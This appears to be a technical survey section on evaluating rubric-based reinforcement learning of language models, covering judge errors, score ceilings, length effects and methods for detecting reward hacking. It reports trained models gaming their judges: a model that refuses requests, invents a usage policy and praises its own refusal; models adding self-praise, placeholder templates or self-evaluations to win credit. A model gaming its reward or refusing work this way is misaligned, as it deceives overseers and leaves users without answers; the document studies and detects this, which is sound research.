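A yes/no criterion registers a change in quality only when a response crosses the threshold for passing. Suppose the clarity of a model's responses follows a bell curve, and average clarity then falls by half a standard deviation. If half of the responses passed at the start, the pass rate falls from 50% to 31%. If the average response started two standard deviations above the threshold, the same decline lowers the pass rate only from 98% to 93%. Pass rates often reach 100% in training. In the *RuACT* run, every response in the group met the criterion in more than a third of cases.

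The judge's errors can narrow the range of possible scores. With a true positive rate of 0.95, a dimension on which every response is perfect scores 0.95, so a curve that levels off there may have no room left to rise. With a false positive rate of 0.35, a dimension on which every response fails still scores 0.35.

*Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) describes a ceiling of this kind in a comparison of AI systems that design teaching activities. The judge scored all the systems near the maximum on several criteria, and the largest difference between systems was less than 7% of the scale. However, expert teachers described clear differences in creativity and usefulness in their written comments. The teachers' numerical ratings were also inconclusive, which suggests the rubric was at least part of the cause.

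When scores on a dimension are close to the maximum, a judge can compare an early and a late response to the same prompt and decide which is better on that dimension. It should see each pair in both orders, since judges can favour a position. Another option is to replace yes/no verdicts with a scale, but the way a scale is numbered can affect the grades. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels without changing their descriptions. Judges were less consistent across the two numberings than when they graded twice with the same one, although the size of the effect varied widely. Anyone who switches to a finer scale therefore has to use it for all checkpoints, including the early ones.

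### The grouping of criteria can hide or create a decline

The way criteria are grouped into dimensions can hide a decline. Suppose communication has four equally weighted kinds of criteria, and during training their scores change by −0.12 for conciseness, +0.04 for structure, +0.08 for tone and +0.06 for plain language. If all four form one dimension, its score rises by 0.015. If a researcher combines only conciseness and structure into a "clarity" dimension, its score falls by 0.04, even though structure improved. If conciseness is its own dimension, its score falls by 0.12.

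All three curves are correct averages of the same verdicts, but they suggest different conclusions. Some criteria could also belong to more than one group. For example, "Summarizes the three warning signs in one sentence" concerns both completeness and conciseness, but a classifier has to choose one. Whitened curves also require choosing an order for the dimensions.

Separate curves are most likely to mislead when researchers choose how to group the criteria after seeing the results. Among many possible groups, some will have declined by chance, and a search for declines will find them. Xia and colleagues had a good reason to single out conciseness, but their conciseness curve comes from the same training run that suggested the idea, so it isn't independent confirmation. A second run that treated conciseness as a separate dimension from the start could provide that confirmation.

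If the verdicts are stored, a program can measure how unusual a decline in the conciseness score is. It draws random groups of criteria, each the same size as the conciseness group, and calculates how much each group's score changed. If a tenth of the random groups fell at least as far as conciseness did, the decline is weak evidence of a change specific to conciseness. Each random group should take as many criteria from each prompt as the conciseness group does, because verdicts on the same response are related.

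### Longer responses move several scores at once

A single change in behaviour, such as writing longer responses, can move the curves for several dimensions, so these movements aren't separate findings. Suppose each relevant statement in a response has an independent 10% chance of meeting a particular completeness criterion. A response with ten statements meets it 65% of the time, and one with twenty meets it 88% of the time, even if the model has become no better at choosing what to say. The extra statements may also raise the score for context awareness, by covering more kinds of user, and lower the score for conciseness.

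This gain is real in one sense, because the longer response contains more of the required material. But a judge may also favour long responses regardless of what they contain. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no such bias when small models graded exam answers with a rubric. That finding may not apply to open-ended questions, because the official answer carried nearly all the weight in those rubrics, and a criterion such as "explains the risks clearly" gives the judge much less to check against.

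Judges can also overlook padding. When Hu and colleagues added repetition to a text, GPT-3.5 lowered the text's fluency score by only 0.20, although the definition of fluency mentioned repetition. Human annotators tended to miss it too. A conciseness curve may therefore understate how much wordier the responses have become.

As in *Focal Reward*, a different way of combining the verdicts can give similar scores with shorter responses. Yazdani and colleagues replaced the weighted total with an estimate of overall quality based on the pattern of verdicts. Across three models, typical responses were 11% to 48% shorter than with the weighted total, while the average share of criteria met was between 0.2 points lower and 1.7 points higher.

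Two experiments can separate the effects of length. Adding irrelevant text to early responses and grading them again shows whether the judge rewards length itself. Asking the late model to answer within the early model's typical length shows which gains survive. Comparing only early and late responses of equal length takes less work, but it can mislead because the late model's short responses may mostly answer simple questions. The comparison should at least be between responses to the same prompt.

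### Some dimensions fall by chance

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the prompts and the responses the model samples. Suppose training has no real effect on any of six dimensions, but these choices move each score independently, with a standard deviation of 0.03. In a single run, there is a 65% chance that at least one dimension falls by more than 0.03.

Repeating the run helps only if the test for a decline is strict enough. With three runs, the probability that at least one of the six dimensions falls in every run by chance is 55%, but the probability that one falls by more than 0.03 in every run is only about 2%. Naming the dimension in advance also helps, because a particular dimension falls in all three runs by chance only one time in eight.

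Confidence intervals over prompts don't include variation between training runs. Yazdani and colleagues, for example, trained each model only once per method, so their intervals don't show whether a second training run would give the same ranking of methods.

When evaluating a single checkpoint, sampling more responses is usually better than grading the same response again. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), variation between a model's responses was about 1.6 to 3.1 times as large as variation between repeated gradings. Repeated gradings of one response also aren't independent, and treating them as independent makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

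When researchers test many curves, they need a stricter standard for each. The Holm correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 27 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/27, the next below 0.05/26, and so on until one fails. Rao and Callison-Burch applied it to 27 comparisons between language-model judges and Jev, a cheaper model that returns only probabilities. Eight differences seemed significant before the correction and four after it. But the correction can't make up for missing training runs, because p-values from a single run, like its confidence intervals, leave out the variation between runs.

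### The rubric or the judge changes during training

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and a response meets eight, for a score of 0.80. A researcher then replaces four of those eight with harder criteria, and the response meets only one of the new ones, so its score falls to 0.50. If this happens partway through a run, the curve drops by 0.30 even though the model hasn't changed.

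Grading the responses from that checkpoint with both rubrics shows the size of the jump. But adding 0.30 to all later scores doesn't make them comparable with earlier ones, because the model may improve faster on the new criteria than it would have on the old ones. Comparing scores across the whole run requires a fixed evaluation rubric.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* shows that a judge's verdict on a criterion can depend on which others it sees in the same call. Adding new criteria beside the old ones can therefore change the verdicts on the old ones, so the judge should score the old criteria in a separate call, in their original order.

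The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites evidence that safety judges' verdicts drift when the rubric's wording changes slightly. Sunkavalli tested paraphrased scoring instructions and ranked the judges by strictness under each version. The ranking stayed much the same in Portuguese (rank correlation 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56).

A new version of the judge can have an even larger effect. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and strictness shifted in every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 on a 1,000-point scale. Grading a fixed set of 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the smallest, 19 points, required about 100 essays. The same check works during training. If the judge regrades a fixed set of old responses at every checkpoint,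 any drift in their scores must come from the judge.

A fixed rubric can become too easy for the model. Researchers can then add a second rubric with harder criteria and use it to grade the stored responses from all earlier checkpoints, so that the curves for both rubrics cover the whole run.

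## How can real gains be told from gains only the training judge sees?

The training judge's scores alone can't show whether a gain is real. Researchers check by using a second judge, comparing the model's answers with those it writes when it can read the rubric, or searching the training logs for shortcuts.

### The two-judge test

At every checkpoint, the model answers a fixed set of prompts, and both the training judge and a stronger reference judge grade the same responses against the same rubrics. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the reference judge's score falls, the later gains are suspect.

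Yang and colleagues ran this test every 20 steps in their medical run with Qwen3-8B, using HealthBench-Hard prompts. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to as much as 44 points.

The reference score declined modestly in this run, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, 3 points below its peak. The much steeper fall in the science run is stronger evidence.

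A constant bias moves a judge's score curve up or down without changing its shape, so it can't make two judges' curves move in opposite directions. On a single criterion, fixed error rates can't either, because they shrink a real change but don't reverse it, as long as the judge does better than chance. If the two judges' scores for a criterion do move in opposite directions, at least one judge's error rates must have changed.

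However, the two judges' total scores can diverge even when their error rates stay fixed. Suppose completeness rises by 0.20, conciseness falls by 0.20, and the two have equal weight. The training judge registers 90% of the change in completeness but only 30% of the change in conciseness, while the reference judge registers 70% and 90%. The training judge's total then rises by 0.06 and the reference judge's total falls by 0.02. The reward is still faulty, but the fault is that the training judge was bad at grading conciseness from the start.

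The reference judge's errors can also change as the model changes. If it grades long, heavily formatted answers too harshly, its scores will fall as the model's answers get longer, even if their quality stays the same. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out from the two curves, so they also examined the responses and the individual verdicts. Responses from late in training were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. At step 600, the training judge accepted 41.5% of the medical criteria when the reference judge rejected them, and the reverse happened on 2.5%.

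The templates support the view that the model was exploiting the training judge. The one-sided disagreement is weaker evidence, because a reference judge that was just stricter would also produce it. Experts could check more directly by grading some responses from early and late in training to see whether the reference judge's error rates stayed the same.

### When both judges make the same mistake

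If a trick raises both judges' scores equally, the difference between the scores doesn't change. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *STAR-GRPO* that any test based only on that difference is then no better than tossing a coin, because its false-alarm rate and miss rate add up to at least 100%.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case. Its judges gave each response an overall score from 0 to 9 instead of grading a rubric. The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and the training judges were smaller Qwen3 models fine-tuned to reproduce its scores. When the training judges scored responses immediately, the training and reference scores diverged, as usual. When they reasoned before scoring, the reference score also rose to a high level.

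The responses behind those high scores were bad. A small Llama model had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. It won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena-Hard v2.0, with GPT-4.1 as judge.

The reasoning judges had learned from the reference judge's reasoning, so they probably shared its weaknesses. But the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. Using a reference judge from another company is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that such tricks will be caught. Liu and colleagues discovered this one by reading the responses.

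*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that two judges from different model families disagreed on about 12% of items in each of eight runs, and treats this as evidence that they scored independently. The disagreement shows that neither judge duplicates the other, but judges that disagree this often on ordinary answers can still both overrate answers that exploit a weakness they share.

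### Choosing the judges

Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three reference judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Before training, they compared candidate training judges with the panel's majority vote on Qwen2.5-7B's responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts.

| Candidate training judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science |
|---|---|---|
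| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% |

The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. Each was used to train Qwen2.5-7B in each subject. Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of verdicts.

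Agreement with the panel doesn't prove a judge is right. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the judges against about 3,200 expert labels per subject. They used macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies passes and how well it identifies fails. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored in the same range, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5.

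Measured against the experts' labels, the weak judge was only 4 to 6 points behind the strong one, and the panel was no better than the strong judge. The labelled responses came from GPT-4 models, so the comparison can't show how accurately any judge grades a model that has trained against it.

### The exploitation rate

A gap between two scores includes mistakes that the training judge made before training began. To isolate what the model has just learned, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at newly credited criteria: those that the training judge marks as met now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, 25 updates earlier. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three reference judges reject:

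$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over all criteria for all evaluation prompts. $N$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Here is a small example:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge before | Training judge now | Panel members who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the bleeding risk | 4 | no | yes | 3 |
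| Suggests paracetamol | 2 | no | yes | 0 |
| Suggests ice or rest | 2 | no | yes | 1 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | yes | yes | 0 |

The training judge newly credits three criteria, with a total weight of 8. The panel unanimously rejects only the one on paracetamol, so the rate is 2/8, or 25%. If two rejections were enough, the criterion on ice or rest would count too and the rate would be 50%. The criterion on plain language doesn't count either way, because the training judge had already accepted it.

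Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained two larger models, Qwen2.5-14B and 32B, on the medical prompts with the weak judge, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

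Mahmoud and colleagues call these rates lower bounds because a single dissenting panel member is enough to keep a criterion from being counted. The rates are lower bounds only if the panel's unanimous rejections are correct, and those rejections had a macro-F1 of only about 80 against the experts' labels.

The share of new credits that are false can also rise without any increase in false credits. For example, if the model earns 60 valid and 40 false new credits early in training, then 10 valid and 20 false ones later, the share rises from 40% to 67% even though the number of false credits has halved. Some new credits also come from sampling noise, which comparing two sets of responses from the untrained model would reveal.

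HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, is an outside check. The medical model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. (The paper describes this as losing 25% of the gain, but its listed scores give 19%.) The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. By this measure, most of the early gain with the weak judge was real.

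### What the training judges wrongly accepted

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the new credits that the whole panel had rejected into three kinds of mistake:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. For example, a judge accepts a warning about bleeding although the criterion also asks for two symptoms to watch for.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something the response never stated. A response that only says "check with your doctor first" gets credit for explaining the bleeding risk.
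- In 29.4%, the judge accepted something related but different. A response that mentions stomach upset gets credit for a criterion about bleeding.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes reflect general limits of grading against a rubric. But the sorting method may have contributed to the similarity. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each case, which had to name a structural failure and leave out the subject matter, and a smaller model then assigned it to a category. Having people sort a sample would be a useful check.

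The proportions also barely changed during training. The model doesn't seem to have switched to new ways of earning false credit, so a researcher who reads a few dozen examples early in a run would probably recognize most of the later ones.

### The self-internalization gap

The panel is expensive, and Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a measure that uses no judge. This measure, the self-internalization gap, compares what the model writes when it can read the rubric with what it tends to write from the prompt alone.

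At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the model's instructions and sampled ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the model considered each response with the rubric in view and without it. If $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ are the average log-probabilities per token in these two cases, the gap is

$$\Delta=\text{mean}\left(\ell^{\text{prompt}}-\ell^{\text{cond}}\right)$$

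The gap is normally negative, because these responses are more probable with the rubric that prompted them. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it. The gap is then −0.3, which means that a typical token is 74% as probable without the rubric as with it. If training narrows the gap to −0.1, that figure rises to 90%, and the model has come closer to writing without the rubric what it would write with it.

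The gap would also narrow if the rubric-guided responses got worse, so Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel grade those responses from both runs that used the weak judge. The responses' scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Without the rubric in its instructions, the model scored no higher than 0.38 in medicine and 0.36 in science at these checkpoints. When given the rubric, even the untrained model could write answers that met it much better than the trained model's answers without it.

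Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two curves that climb early and then level off will be highly correlated, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the reference score's peak, whereas the training judge's score was highest at or near the end.

The gap was a good guide to when to stop training, but the benefit was small. In the medical runs with the weak judge, across three model sizes, stopping where the gap was narrowest would have lost at most 0.13% of the reference reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's highest score.

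Response length doesn't seem to explain the result. In medicine, responses became 4.1 times as long under the weak judge and 2.8 times as long under the strong one, yet the gap stopped narrowing only under the weak judge. However, each of these runs used a single random seed and a Qwen2.5 model. The measure also relies on the rubric, so it can't detect losses the rubric doesn't cover. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing even though judges without the rubric came to prefer the untrained model.

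### Planting a known bias

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when gaming began, so it is hard to tell whether a detector found it in time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting the flaw themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to the reward:

$$R_{\text{biased}}=R_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b$$

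$R_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary rubric score between 0 and 1. A second judge looks for one chosen feature out of four and sets $b$ to 1 if it finds it. The four features were particular words, a tone that includes blessings, praise of the response itself, and a fixed format. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the model can gain half a point from something irrelevant to quality.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, perhaps because the model initially rarely produced those features there.

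Exploiting the bias made the model worse at its task. On HealthBench, the model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bias. But such damage may not show up on a general benchmark. The self-praising model trained on VerInstruct lost 8.0 points on IFBench, a test of instruction following, while its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, barely changed, from 10.3 before training to 10.5 after. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge favors some of the same patterns.

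### Dating the onset

Wang and colleagues combine two signals to decide when exploitation began: the average difference between the biased and clean rewards, and the share of responses scoring at least 0.99 that have the planted feature. They average both over five steps to reduce noise.

The onset is the first step at which both signals exceed their thresholds. Any single choice of thresholds would be arbitrary, so the researchers tried 12 combinations, pairing 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 for the difference with 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% for the share. A difference of 0.10 means that a fifth of all responses earned the bonus. The researchers used the most common result as the onset and the full range of results as its uncertainty.

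| Run | Onset (range) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the shortcut was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps. It is the odds of finding the shortcut in a good answer (a clean score above 0.5) divided by the odds of finding it in any other answer. If the ratio is above 1, the shortcut was more common in good answers, so training reinforces it along with whatever made those answers good, even before the bonus has much effect. Wang and colleagues argue that this is why shortcuts with higher odds ratios appeared earlier.

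The table mostly fits that explanation, but there are only six runs, and the two late ones both involve self-praise. The paper's tests with other bonus sizes weaken the case further. It repeats the runs for words on HealthBench and format on VerInstruct with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and calculates the odds ratios over the first 30 steps as well as the first 60. In five of the six comparisons, the words had the lower odds ratio, but the model exploited them much earlier than the format. The link may still hold within one dataset. In both cases, exploitation started earlier with a larger bonus, moving from step 133 to step 70 for the words on HealthBench.

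### Searching the logs

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches ordinary training logs for when a shortcut began to spread. It reads the prompts, rubrics, responses and total rewards, but does not see the clean reward and bonus separately. It compares early and late responses to guess what the shortcut is, then counts how often it occurs to narrow down the onset.

The better of two versions detected all six cases. It estimated the onset to within 16 steps in five runs. For format on VerInstruct, its estimate was 82 steps late but still inside the range, because the shortcut spread so gradually. A simpler monitor that read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps missed three cases. Claude Code, a general coding agent, found all six when it ran on the same underlying model as the better version, but its errors totaled 198 steps, compared with 120 for the better version.

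These results don't include a false-alarm rate, because the evaluation left out the two runs in which the model didn't exploit the bias. Each planted shortcut was also a single large bias that was easy to recognize in text. A real judge may have many small biases, and false credit for half-met criteria would be much harder to find by counting phrases.

CHERRL's clean reward can also be wrong. Two of the researchers graded responses from 24 steps, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also trains on the clean reward, so it could learn to exploit that judge's mistakes without widening the measured difference.

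### Costs and blind spots

| Test | What it needs | Cost in the published runs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | A stronger judge | 1,000 reference gradings per checkpoint | Tricks that work on both judges |
| Exploitation rate | Every verdict, and a panel | 900 panel gradings per checkpoint | Tricks that work on any panel member |
| Self-internalization gap | The model's token probabilities | 3,000 extra responses per checkpoint, no judge | Which criteria are at fault |
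| Log-reading agent | Stored responses and rewards | About $0.05 per run | Shortcuts with no clear pattern in the text |

The reference judge is usually the main expense. Yang and colleagues' reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost 20 times as much per input token as their training judge, GPT-4o-mini. Having the reference judge score only a sample can save money. In *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026), the training judge scored all of the test items, about 50,000, and a larger judge scored 1,000 of them. The larger judge's average had a margin of error of about 0.03, and the paper treats smaller differences as ties.

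The share of extreme rewards can give a warning without running a reference judge. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the share of rewards that are either 0 or at least 0.99. In its experiments, where each round of training also shaped the rubrics for the next, this share crossed a warning threshold one round before performance collapsed. The share also rises when a model has really mastered its rubrics, so a rise is better treated as a reason to run a reference judge than as a substitute for one.

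### Running the tests on each dimension

A two-judge test on the total can miss a problem in a single dimension. Here is an invented run:

| | Completeness (60%) | Accuracy (20%) | Conciseness (20%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge, start | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Training judge, end | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Reference judge, start | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Reference judge, end | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.59 |

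The total score rose under both judges, so the test on totals did not detect a problem. The training judge scored all three dimensions higher, but the reference judge scored only completeness higher, by enough to outweigh its lower scores for accuracy and conciseness.

The breakdown needs no extra grading if both judges return a verdict on every criterion. But scores on dimensions that few rubrics cover are noisy, so the reference judge's sample should include extra prompts whose rubrics cover those dimensions.

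The exploitation rate can be computed for a single dimension by including only that dimension's criteria in both sums. A rare dimension may have only a few newly credited criteria at each checkpoint, so researchers will often have to pool several checkpoints. The share of extreme rewards doesn't work for single dimensions, because a dimension with one yes/no criterion always scores 0 or 1.

The self-internalization gap is harder to split by dimension. Researchers could put only the conciseness criteria in the model's instructions and measure the gap for those. But Mahmoud and colleagues tested the gap only with whole rubrics, and its close link with the reference score may not hold for a single dimension.

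## Can a response meet more of the rubric and still get worse?

The two-judge test compares two judges' verdicts under the same rubric. If the rubric leaves out something that matters, neither judge scores it, so both scores can rise while the responses get worse. Detecting this requires a rubric-free judgement, in which the judge sees the prompt and the responses but not the criteria.

Mahmoud and colleagues made this comparison for the medical run with the strong training judge, in which the exploitation rate stayed low. The three models on the reference panel compared the trained and untrained Qwen2.5-7B's responses to 500 prompts. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

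### The two comparisons side by side

These are the majority verdicts on the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie:

| | Without rubric: untrained better | Without rubric: trained better |
|---|---|---|
| With rubric: untrained better | 51 | 8 |
| With rubric: trained better | 304 | 69 |

Which model the rubric favoured hardly predicted which one the judges preferred when they didn't use the rubric. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 82% of the prompts where the rubric favoured the trained model, and on 86% of those where it favoured the untrained one.

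In the rubric-free comparison, each judge saw every pair in both orders and rated both responses from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the test with the same models on HealthBench prompts:

| Dimension | Medical test prompts | Change | HealthBench prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | +1.07 | 4.60 → 5.44 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | −0.85 | 4.78 → 4.36 | −0.42 |
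| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | −2.91 | 5.42 → 4.04 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | −1.10 | 5.82 → 5.56 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | −0.15 | 5.11 → 5.14 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | −1.02 | 4.64 → 4.41 | −0.24 |

Of the five dimensions, only completeness clearly improved. On the medical test prompts, the trained model would score higher on a weighted average of the five only if completeness counted almost five times as much as each of the others. On HealthBench, completeness would have to count about 2.4 times as much.

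Accurate grading during training reduces the drop in overall rating. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak training judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one. But even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons.

### What the rubrics reward

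Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the remaining loss comes from what the rubrics reward. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts into two main kinds. Presence criteria reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Absence criteria require it to be free of errors or of some specified fault. The table shows how much weight each kind carried and how often responses met it before and after training:

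| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence criteria** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
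| Avoids a specified fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence criteria** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The remaining 1.1% of the weight fits neither kind. Nearly all of the rise in the total, from 29.2% to 42.7%, came from presence criteria. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, which a model can add to almost any medical answer.

The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble. As a result, the reward favours adding material. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine that each require a particular fact and one that forbids false medical statements. A short, accurate response that meets four of the nine scores 0.5. A longer version that meets seven of them but includes a false statement scores 0.7. Further false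 statements don't lower the score, because the response has already failed the criterion on errors.

The rubrics test accuracy more than the split between 90.2% and 8.6% suggests. About half of the weight goes to criteria such as stating that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and a response that gets this backwards should fail that criterion. The main thing missing is a check on everything else in the response.

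The results for absence criteria also fit the explanation only partly. Their decline comes entirely from criteria that name specific faults. The rubric judges found slightly more responses free of errors after training, although the rubric-free judges rated factual correctness lower.

### Longer responses with more claims

The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during the strong-judge medical run. To see whether length and errors were connected with the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues counted the factual claims in responses to 200 prompts at eight checkpoints. They subtracted each prompt's average from its results, so that differences between easy and hard prompts would not affect the correlations. Length covers 500 prompts:

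| Share of criteria met | Length | Total claims | Incorrect claims | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence criteria | +0.53 | +0.44 | +0.20 | −0.01 |
| Absence criteria | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

As the model met more presence criteria for a prompt, its responses tended to contain more incorrect claims. But the share of claims that were wrong was unrelated to the number of presence criteria met, so the extra errors seem to come from the responses making more claims overall.

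Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these findings are correlational. Subtracting each prompt's average removes differences between prompts, but not the upward trends that these quantities shared during training. Showing that presence criteria cause the extra length and errors would require changing the criteria's weight and training again, which they name as a next step.

### How far can the rubric-free judges be trusted?

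The rubric-free judges followed instructions that put long answers at a disadvantage. For factual correctness, a response scored 5 if it had one or two incorrect claims, 3 if it had three or four, and 1 if it had five or more. At a 5% error rate, a response with 20 claims contains one error and scores 5, while a response with 60 claims contains three errors and scores 3. The judges also had to score a response that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter one that is fully accurate.

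Counting errors is defensible in medicine, where each false claim could mislead a patient. But with this method, the 0.85-point loss on correctness doesn't show that the model's individual claims became less reliable. The loss on conciseness is harder to attribute to the instructions, because the responses did become almost three times as long. No doctors took part in the rubric-free comparison, so nobody has confirmed that the trained model's answers were worse overall.

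In the same run, however, the score on HealthBench's physician-written criteria rose by almost half. HealthBench has more absence criteria than the training rubrics, but they carry 22.5% of the weight, while presence criteria carry 76.1%. The higher score is therefore good evidence that responses contained more of what physicians wanted, but weaker evidence that they were better overall.

On HealthBench, the two kinds of judgement also disagreed less. With ties excluded, the judges preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts when given the rubric and on 43% when not. Responses became 1.7 times as long, compared with 2.8 times on the medical test prompts, and all the losses in judgements made without the rubric were smaller. This is consistent with length causing much of the loss, but two sets of prompts are too few to establish it.

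Arena-Hard is a better counterexample because its judge compares whole answers without a rubric. In Xia and colleagues' chat run, conciseness fell, but the Arena-Hard score late in training was still almost 6 points above its starting value. Judges in such comparisons often favour long answers, so some of this gain may come from length.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, report win rates with and without a correction for length. They trained three Qwen models on rubrics that a language model had written directly from the prompts. These are the results on AlpacaEval 2.0:

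| Model | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.48 → 19.81 | 15.62 → 18.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.70 → 32.89 | 28.93 → 30.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.84 → 51.94 | 39.95 → 41.73 |

Correcting for length removed about three quarters of the 7B model's gain and a smaller share of the other two models' gains, but all three still improved. Rubric training can therefore produce answers that a judge prefers overall, even when length is accounted for.

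The results are compatible if judges differ in how they weigh added content against added length and errors. The medical model's responses contained more of the required facts, but also more padding and more false claims. A HealthBench rubric mainly rewards the added facts, while the rubric-free medical judges were told to penalise padding and false claims. The runs also differ in subject, and extra detail may help someone who asks for a travel plan more than someone who asks whether two drugs interact.

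The rubrics may also have differed in length. Those in the medical analysis averaged about 26 criteria per prompt, and a short answer can hardly meet that many. The rubrics that Yang and colleagues generated directly averaged 4.36 criteria on one benchmark. But Xia and colleagues took their chat rubrics from the same collection as the medical ones, so the number of criteria may not explain their result.

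### Adding criteria about faults

If rubrics put too much weight on what to include, an obvious fix is to add criteria about what to avoid. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues use a strong version of this fix, attaching a veto to critical criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the developers of RIFL, a rubric-training method for instruction following, saw models write long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge and proposed criteria against such tricks.

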